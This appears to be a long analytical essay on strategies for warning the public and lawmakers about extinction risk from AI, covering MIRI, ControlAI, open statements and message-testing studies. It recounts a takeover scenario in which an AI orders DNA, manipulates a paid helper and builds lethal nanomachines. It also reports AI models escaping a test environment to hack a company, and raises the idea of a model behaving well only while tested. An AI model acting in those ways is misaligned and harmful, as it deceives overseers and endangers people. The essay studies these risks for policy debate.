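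Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that about 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Paul Slovic, a psychologist on the team, said that people's gut reactions to nanotechnology mattered more than any other factor, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. After reading a balanced account, hierarchical individualists were more likely to see mainly benefits, and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to see mainly risks, than similar people who had read nothing.

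In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan also said that pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect". He argued that people who like commerce and technology look for news about new inventions, so they favoured nanotechnology before they were well informed about it.

In a second experiment, the team attributed the arguments to invented policy experts whose values readers could guess. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. The cultural groups disagreed less when they saw experts like themselves on both sides. This suggests that risk communicators may achieve more by recruiting unexpected messengers than by improving their leaflets.

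The third experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians more risk, and pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. The researchers hoped that a profitable way of cleaning up the environment would please everybody, but it did not. Telling people that nanotechnology could protect them from arsenic in groundwater or from biological weapons made them think nanotechnology was riskier. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that anxiety about these threats spread to nanotechnology.

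None of these studies tested a warning about extinction. Kahan and Rejeski acknowledge that the studies used invented experts and artificial conditions. They thought nanotechnology was poised to become as divisive as nuclear power, but it never did. People may split along cultural lines when a researcher makes them think about a subject, but not think about it again afterwards.

### Nanomachines in stories of AI takeover

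Grey goo had mostly dropped out of the news by the end of that decade, but nanotechnology returned in scenarios where AI uses it to kill people. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described an early version of this scenario in a 2008 book chapter. An AI with an internet connection works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the result is diamond-like bacteria that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

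This story avoids one of Phoenix and Drexler's objections, that a runaway replicator would be very hard to build and hardly anyone would want one. A superintelligence might find one easier to build, and might want people out of the way. But the story still depends on the chemistry that Smalley disputed, and also on an AI able to master that chemistry without years of failed experiments.

The case for including such detail is that people reasonably ask how a computer program could hurt them and, without an answer, imagine an army of robots or assume that someone would pull the plug. Yudkowsky's story requires only email, money and a person who doesn't know who is paying. Parts of it have also held up. When Drexler wrote *Engines*, some biochemists saw little hope of designing proteins soon, because they could not predict how a chain would fold. By 2020 the AI system AlphaFold could predict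 the structures of most proteins accurately, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. That is far from a molecular factory, but a critic who had dismissed the first step would have been wrong. Serious forecasts also still include the technology. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats it as a possible stage of growth driven by AI, alongside fully automated robot factories.

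The case against is that every extra step gives a sceptic something to attack. A chemist who finds the diamond bacteria absurd may conclude that the whole argument about AI is absurd, although it does not depend on any particular weapon. For everyone else, the story has the old problem of grey goo. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nobody has any experience of swarms of nanomachines taking people apart molecule by molecule, so it sounds like a film. (Whether vivid detail also makes a disaster seem likelier than it is belongs to the research on judgement.)

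Yudkowsky's usual defence is that the story is only an example. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair point about the argument, but it also seems like a good reason to leave out the details of the story. An advocate who needs an example for a lay audience could use an engineered disease, which requires no new kind of machine and is easy to picture for people who lived through a pandemic. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, uses biological weapons in its worst ending. No experiment seems to have compared the two versions on ordinary listeners, so this advice rests on plausibility and on what happened to grey goo.

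### Why the warning failed

It is unclear whether the grey goo warning failed. Forty years after *Engines*, nobody has built a free-living nanoscale replicator from scratch or come close, and the public has so far lost nothing by ignoring the danger. But the warning did not achieve what its advocates wanted. Joy wanted researchers to stop, and they carried on. Drexler wanted serious study of molecular manufacturing, but it took twenty years to get one committee to examine it.

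The explanation that fiction made the warning look ridiculous has the least support. *Prey* and similar fiction gave critics an easy target and probably made the subject embarrassing for scientists, but Smalley had published his case against assemblers before *Prey* appeared. Most of grey goo's fame also came from fiction. The British survey found that most people had never heard of nanotechnology, so it is hard to argue that the public had dismissed the warning as ridiculous.

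Institutional interest explains more, at least in the United States. It accounts for the altered bill and for why people examined Drexler's technical claims so little before rejecting them. Smalley had a field to protect and, as Baum notes, believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for it. But although funders control grants and conference programmes, they could not stop Joy from publishing in *Wired* or newspapers from running the story, and in Britain the establishment responded to the scare by commissioning an inquiry.

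It also mattered that the public had no clear demand to act on. Joy asked scientists everywhere to abandon whole fields, while Drexler wanted the United States and its allies to develop the technology quickly because he thought holding back would amount to unilateral disarmament. These requests contradicted each other, and a frightened reader could do little about either. The campaign about nanoparticles had a product, a manufacturer and a regulator to target, and it had some success. Since 2013, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to print "nano" beside such ingredients on the label.

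There was also better evidence about nanoparticles, because toxicologists could test them in cell cultures and rats. No one could test a replicator, and by 2004 Drexler, who had proposed the idea, was saying that there was no need to build one. Weak science is therefore the best explanation overall. Drexler's opponents had not refuted molecular manufacturing, but the extinction scenario depended on a machine that nobody could demonstrate. A clearer demand would have given supporters something to do, but they still would have had no answer if a minister asked who was building a replicator.

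People who warn about AI have an advantage here, because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and voters in 2026 use those companies' products. The grey goo warning failed to interest a public that had barely heard of nanotechnology, which is weak evidence that an extinction warning about AI must also fail.

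## The case for stating the extinction risk plainly

In research from 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people in the United States and the Netherlands to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. More than 90% did not mention AI or robots, and typically named climate change, asteroids or pandemics instead. The answers would probably differ now, but advocates of plain warnings base their case on this kind of result. Voters can't demand protection from a risk that has never occurred to them, and a campaigner who talks only about jobs or fake videos leaves them no better informed about it.

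Some advocates add that people have a right to know. When faced with the complaint that success shouldn't mean giving more people nightmares, one of the Observatory's researchers replied that nobody they knew wished they hadn't been told about climate change in the 1990s. The comparison assumes that the warning about AI is correct, which sceptics dispute. But anyone who believes the warning and keeps quiet about it bears some burden to justify their silence.

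### A large demand needs a stated reason

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley, spent years on technical research into making AI safe. MIRI (2024) then announced that it would put policy and communications first. Its new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. It does not want a permanent ban, because it hopes humanity will build superintelligence once somebody knows how to do so safely.

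MIRI bases its strategy on the view that politicians build coalitions by trading concessions. It expects this bargaining to weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until the law is ineffective. It thinks lawmakers will insist on a strong enough law only if they "actually get it" and understand that superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, "including their children". A worldwide shutdown would be an absurd response to fake videos but makes sense as a response to the risk of extinction, so an advocate who calls for one without mentioning extinction leaves out the reason for such a large demand.

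Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, stick to ideas that politicians consider respectable, and save its credibility. Its communications manager answered that many other organisations were already doing this. The manager wrote that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version" in public, which left "a void at the candid end" of the debate. MIRI also believes that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them.

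Euphemism may also make a warning less believable. Listeners judge how worried to be partly from how worried the speaker seems, and a campaigner who says that everyone could die and then asks for a reporting requirement sounds as if they don't believe it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a similar argument in his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. In his experience, people react very differently to the same concern depending on whether the speaker seems ashamed of it.

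The 2024 strategy called for "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the following year. Its argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, so they are unsure what it will pursue elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. They expect a superintelligence's goals to stray at least as far from what its makers intended, and expect it to have no reason to keep people alive.

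The last part of the book proposes an international treaty to stop the work, which governments would enforce, as a last resort, with military strikes on illegal data centres. A reader who hadn't read the preceding chapters would think this proposal deranged. MIRI's point about large demands is most convincing here.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns with a similar message. Its volunteers protest outside AI companies' offices and lobby politicians for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until their makers can show that they are safe. (MIRI doesn't organize protests, although some of its staff join them.) One of PauseAI's successes came from a much narrower complaint, which people could support without having any view on extinction. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused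 Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing.

The argument from large demands therefore applies mainly to people who make them. A group that wants safety tests or liability rules can ask for them on other grounds, and those measures might reduce the extinction risk too. MIRI itself also makes a smaller request, that governments prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls on computing hardware that would let them halt AI development later if they chose to. Many people who doubt the book's thesis could support that.

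MIRI's remark that nobody else was speaking candidly about the risk is also out of date. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece from September 2026, Miotti describes an Anthropic engineer who resigned, warning that people building superintelligence "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Others now state the risk plainly too, which makes it easier for a politician to repeat the warning and harder for MIRI to claim that nobody else will.

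### Three statements compared

Much of the public argument about extinction from AI has centred on three open statements, which differ in whether they mention extinction and whether they include a request. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, organised the first and third. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the second.

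| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Open letter of several paragraphs | One sentence | One sentence with a short introduction |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, "loss of control of our civilization" | Extinction | A list in the introduction, ending with extinction |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That reducing the risk be "a global priority" | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support |
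| Some signatories | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | Bengio and Hinton; Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen |

The pause letter made a precise demand but gave scattered reasons for it. Within a few lines, it raised propaganda, automation and nonhuman minds that might replace people, so critics could choose which fear to attack. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused.

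In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said at the time that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

A sentence that short gives people little to disagree about. People can sign it whether they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus or that AI will escape human control, and whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. Journalists can print it in full, and pollsters can test it word for word. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

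The drawback is that the sentence gives no probability or mechanism and makes no specific request. The executives who signed it went on training larger models without contradicting it. Some sceptics took this as a sign that the executives did not mean it, or that they were advertising how powerful their products were. Voters can also agree with the sentence without accepting any trade-off, because "a global priority" doesn't specify what should become less of a priority.

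In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that again included a demand. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, but politicians did. Miotti cites the signatures of Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, as proof that the idea appeals across the political spectrum. More than 100,000 people signed, far more than had signed the pause letter, although the demand was much larger. Extinction is mentioned only in the introduction, after economic obsolescence, lost liberties and threats to national security, and not in the sentence people signed, so a signatory could have been thinking mostly about jobs.

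This is a problem for MIRI's view that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" will motivate drastic action. MIRI's defenders can answer that signing a statement online is not drastic action. To enforce a ban against rich companies and rival countries, a government would need a better reason than a list of worries, and would need to keep believing it once the ban became costly.

### ControlAI's approach to British parliamentarians

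Andrea Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has tried stating the risk plainly to lawmakers. It began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no connections among them, and offers each one a briefing about extinction from superintelligence. Its staff inform them of the risk "without mincing words", according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), then ask them to sign a statement and appear on a public list of supporters.

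The statement politicians sign is milder than the briefing they hear. On extinction, signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree only that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk a global priority. They also welcome specialised AI in science and medicine, declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Unlike ControlAI's later statement for Germany, the British text doesn't include a call for a ban.

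In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The signatories in the Commons made up roughly 7% of MPs. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" on 30 July, so it seems to have grown little since May.

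About three staff members did most of this work. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced only an estimated five to ten signatures. By lgonza's count, 246 parliamentarians backed the climate campaign Zero Hour over about five and a half years, or 45 a year, compared with 94 a year for ControlAI.

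The comparison comes from people with a stake in it, since ControlAI staff helped to found lgonza's group, a conflict of interest that the assessment declares. Backing a specific climate bill is also a different commitment from signing three paragraphs. And the 48.5% covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were presumably more open to persuasion than those who ignored the email. Nobody briefed a similar group without mentioning extinction, so the figure is evidence that plain speaking can win signatures, but not that it wins more than a softer approach would.

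Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In one, on 8 January 2026, a peer urged ministers "to publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat to humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed letting ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government later rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

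On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it. They also urged him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined to back the bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

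Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the campaign's view of the danger. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted a G20 accord, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He added that it was not "all doom". He cited a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute and had just dealt with a cyberattack on a ministry. Either may explain his remarks better than the campaign, which was aimed mainly at backbenchers. By lgonza's count, ministers had about one meeting with ControlAI in a period when they held at least 530 on AI with the industry and its allies.

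ControlAI's allies also tend to talk about security rather than extinction when they make law. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that he compared it in the Commons to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control". Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, did call the risk existential when she spoke to Ahmed. But she defined success as governments recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails in place, and Britain investing seriously in its own AI.

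A few supporters are blunter in their own writing. The former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) warned that the chance to avoid "engineering our own extinction" would not come again. ControlAI can fairly claim that its briefings made it easier for someone of his standing to write this, but it has had less success getting the same warning into anything Parliament might pass.

### What happens when people hear the argument

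The Existential Risk Observatory tested whether ordinary news coverage changes minds. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants, for ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants in each survey read one article or watched one video about extinction from AI. Before and after, they listed events that could cause human extinction within the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so.

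Participants' average estimate of the extinction risk from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the video or article, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or ranked it higher, with an average of 40%. Videos raised estimates by nearly five percentage points more than articles did. Participants who had become more aware of the risk widely supported government regulation, but their support for military involvement in AI did not increase.

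These results show that a single article can make someone think about AI killing everyone for at least a few minutes. There was no control group, and participants who answer a question, watch a video about the risk and then see the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to find. The 40% figure also can't reveal a backlash, because the Observatory grouped participants who became less worried with those who did not change. The Observatory did not measure how long the effects lasted, and relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

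A study at Harvard tested a longer and livelier version of the case. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to control than older designs because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked its own questions for 13 minutes.

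About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The survey offered seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was a move of only one answer range, since the middle ranges were 20 points wide. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement was already 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

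Estimates rose most among people least familiar with the subject. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. The average increase was 10 points among people with moderate exposure and three points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

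Advocates can find this encouraging, since most of the public has heard less than a Harvard book-talk audience. A sceptic will reply that the argument works best on people who don't yet know the counterarguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with the objections Kestin raised. Alternatively, the experts may already have heard the arguments. Ten people are too few to decide between these explanations. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts were not more sceptical to begin with.

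The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate was already about 50% before anyone spoke. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after an hour with the speaker, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the true increase was smaller.

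Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same question twice. They also did not contact people again weeks later. They were also the moderator and the speaker, and Soares had a book to promote. They interpret the rise in people's confidence as a sign that beliefs had really changed, but a persuasive speaker who was wrong would also make an audience more confident.

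Like the Observatory's study, this one measured belief rather than action. We can't tell from either study whether anyone later wrote to a politician, or whether a message about jobs or children would have moved the same people further, though the Seismic Foundation has tested competing messages. But both studies are evidence against the idea that people will refuse to listen when somebody mentions extinction. Average estimates rose by six or seven percentage points in each, although one group started at 13.5% and the other at 50.5%.

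### Does certainty cost credibility?

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than most researchers. The Harvard survey took its question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, where the median answer to this wording was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers, but that is still far from "everyone dies". A minister who hears that disaster is certain can easily find a distinguished scientist who disagrees, and may then dismiss the 5% estimate too. Officials already cite the disagreement. When asked about superintelligence in late 2025, the British minister Kanishka Narayan began with the "considerable debate and uncertainty" around it before adding that the possibility must be taken seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

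MIRI expects to be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" for stating the risk plainly, but counts on its reputation for honesty to outlast its reputation for being strange. It doesn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts, or think it needs to. Someone who believes that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, but tells a minister that there is a small risk worth monitoring, has misled the minister about what they think. They will also lose credibility if the minister finds out.

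Yudkowsky and Soares are also predicting only what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they wrote the book because they think people can decide not to. The researchers in the 2023 survey were estimating the overall risk, which includes futures where governments step in. That is why the Harvard version of the question asked people to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded, which may itself have raised their answers. So part of the gap between 5% and near certainty comes from estimating different things, though surely not all of it.

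Another reply is that AI researchers are not neutral judges. People who thought the field would end in catastrophe may have chosen other careers, which would bias the survey's risk estimates downwards. But Kestin and Soares point out that familiarity with the technical difficulties could raise estimates. Advocates who cite Hinton and Bengio as authorities can't then dismiss other researchers because they build AI.

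These replies defend Yudkowsky and Soares's honesty well, but they do less to show that certainty persuades. A claim that everyone will die leaves even less room for correction than Sagan's warning about nuclear winter did. If researchers find a way to make superintelligence moderately safe and the risk falls to 10%, the public may hear only that the pessimists were wrong.

Stating the risk plainly does not require certainty, though. The Center for AI Safety's sentence is about as blunt as a warning can be, and people with very different estimates signed it because it called extinction a risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's models in line with their users' interests, was just as blunt and gave a number. In a post quoted by Mondaq, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Most researchers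 could write something similar without exaggerating their views, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be understating theirs.

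## The case for starting from jobs, children and other present concerns

A campaigner can state the extinction risk plainly and still put no pressure on a government, because even ministers who privately accept the warning spend most of their time and money on what voters rank highly. Some people who worry about extinction from AI would therefore rather start with harms that people already see or expect soon.

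Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They point out that the industry's allies are already funding political committees to elect legislators who dislike regulation, and that only a mobilised public could outweigh them. Worries about jobs and children might mobilise people where warnings about extinction have not, a failure the paper attributes to psychological barriers such as reluctance to think about death. Lawmakers who hear from anxious workers and angry parents at the same time have a reason to act, and the paper calls this pressure "policy demand". The resulting laws could require safety tests and independent audits and impose legal liability, which would also restrain the systems that might kill everyone.

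Google searches give the argument some support. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, even around the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile, and searching for a topic doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Still, one family's story seems to have interested people in regulation after years of expert warnings had failed to do so.

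Talking about present harms may also reach voters who wouldn't rank AI as their top issue, because AI can still matter to them if they see it as part of an issue they do put first. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* argues that Britons already encounter AI through the cost of living, the health service, jobs and housing, often without calling it AI, for instance when software screens their job applications. In its survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A campaigner who talks about work does not have to persuade these people to care about a new subject.

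### The Seismic message test

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI's risks, and its co-authors tested the idea by surveying 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

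The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, every participant saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores varied less than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

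Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst "across all demographics". People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while Trump voters and the oldest participants were the most receptive to messages about weapons.

The result for weapons complicates the paper's conclusion. Weapons of mass destruction can kill huge numbers of people, and few Americans have any experience of them, yet they beat existential risk. People may be put off less by a disaster's size than by not being able to picture how it would happen.

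Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one could change a theme's rank. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. The three messages about existential risk are likewise a small sample of what could be said about it, and the people who chose them already suspected that the theme would fail.

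### How the choices become scores

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message's simplest score is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, all divided by the number of times they saw it. In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
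|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

Because 18 messages are too many for one screen, the Seismic test showed people many different sets of four. Each of the 1,063 participants made choices on 15 screens, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one out of ten. Someone who is worried about everything may give every message a nine, and those ratings wouldn't help a campaigner decide what to print on a leaflet. But MaxDiff doesn't measure how persuasive the messages are in absolute terms. The table in the example would look the same whether all four messages got people to sign a petition or none did.

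More elaborate versions of the method have the same limit. They typically give each message a strength *u* and assume that people choose message *i* as most compelling with probability

*P*(*i*) = e^(*u*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the four messages on the screen. Adding the same amount to every *u* multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. The choices can therefore reveal only the differences between messages. A talk like the one that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard could raise people's estimates of the risk, and extinction could still finish last in a MaxDiff test of the same audience.

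The averages can also hide the people a campaign most needs. In the invented example, ten people found extinction the most compelling of the four messages, and forty chose jobs. If those ten would volunteer every weekend and the forty would do nothing, the extinction message would have built the better movement despite its lowest score. Similarly, a score near zero may mean that everyone was indifferent to a message or that people were sharply divided over it.

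The Seismic test also took place in one sitting. Participants said what they found compelling, but nobody checked whether they later remembered the message or wrote to Congress. So the result is decent evidence about which subject Americans would rather hear about first, but weak evidence about what would make them act.

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had sought funding for it in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal for experiments in the United States and Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, describes the results. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction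 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Extinction came last in both countries, under two different methods, but the top theme differed. Jobs came first in America, where the environment was not an option, but well behind the environment in Britain. The best theme seems to depend partly on which alternatives the researchers include, so a campaigner who reads only the American paper could pick the wrong one.

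Both tests also came before July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People may find it easier to imagine losing control of AI now than they did in October 2025.

### Worry about jobs and what people do about it

In the Seismic focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace. This complicates the strategy, because a message can get the top score by touching a serious worry, and the people it worries may respond by retraining rather than taking political action.

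An earlier experiment had a similar result. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines made people slightly more worried at most, and did not significantly change their views about government safety nets. UC Merced quotes Menon calling people's beliefs about automation "stubborn".

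Opinion may have shifted since. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Simperl's slides, *More fear than hope* (2026), report majority support for retraining guarantees and taxes, and for slowing AI down to protect jobs. Supporting a policy in a survey takes much less effort than campaigning for it, but these answers connect jobs to politics.

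Children may be a better theme than jobs, even though jobs scored higher. Adults may blame themselves for failing to keep up with technology, but few would say that a lonely 13-year-old should have managed a chatbot better. Parents can also name a company and demand that it change its product. Diffusion found that the strongest messages named who was responsible and what choice they were making. That is easier for a chatbot sold to teenagers than for a slow decline in office work.

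Either theme could lose support if it became partisan. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and counted signatures on real petitions. They found limited knowledge and widespread pessimism, and they warn in the subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". A campaign about jobs, for example, could easily become one party's campaign against big business and lose the other party's voters.

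### Which laws would lower the extinction risk?

The strategy also has to turn public anger about one problem into laws that help with another. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate complaints about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies grew into a single agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and accept that a campaign could achieve only symbolic bans or parental controls. The strategy's effect on extinction risk depends on which measures lawmakers choose.

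Rules on chatbots for minors, such as an age check or a ban on romantic conversations with under-18s, could save lives, but they don't limit how capable the next system will be. A company could comply fully and still try to build superintelligence. The rules would help more if they required companies to test a model before releasing it and gave a regulator the staff to check the results, because the regulator could later test for other dangers. But a duty written for child safety would probably cover only products that children use, and a superintelligence might be dangerous inside the company before anyone released it.

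Retraining aid would not directly reduce the risk of extinction and might even raise it slightly, because workers who receive help have less reason to demand that companies slow down. Slowing AI down to protect jobs could do much more to reduce the risk by giving researchers more time to make the systems safe. Worry about jobs can lead to either policy, and polls find majorities for both.

Testing frontier models has the clearest connection to existential risk. It could lower that risk if testers looked for the relevant abilities before the company relied on the model internally, and if somebody had the power to stop the project after a bad result. Without that power, testers could only warn people of the danger. They would also have to contain the models properly, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability. A system that could recognise a test might behave well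 until it was over.

Of the three measures, only frontier testing is aimed at the danger, and it is also the one a worried parent or office worker is least likely to think of asking for. This matters even if campaigns about present harms are much more likely to produce laws. Suppose a campaign about jobs and children has a 30% chance of winning a law, and one such law in ten contains serious controls on frontier models. The campaign then has a 3% chance of winning those controls. A campaign about extinction with only a 5% chance of winning a law would do better if its law always contained them. But if one in three laws about jobs and children contained them, that campaign's chance would be 10%, twice its rival's. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but the two camps disagree largely about what fraction of laws won by campaigning on present harms would contain serious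 controls.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The law that followed covered far more than such material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Critics have failed to get it repealed, and the essay attributes this to cross-party public support for child safety.

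This is good evidence that a law about one harm can expand, but this one has expanded to other kinds of harmful content rather than to limits on what companies may build. The Act also passed in 2023, six years after Russell's death in 2017, which is a long time for anyone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

California seems to offer a closer match. In its 2025 session, the legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and another that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. But the frontier law followed a stronger bill on catastrophic risks that the governor had vetoed the year before. Some of the credit for the law therefore belongs to people who had been warning openly about catastrophe, and the chatbot law may have had little to do with its passage. The essay concedes that the overlap between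 present harms and frontier rules is its least proven claim.

### What people will support without fearing catastrophe

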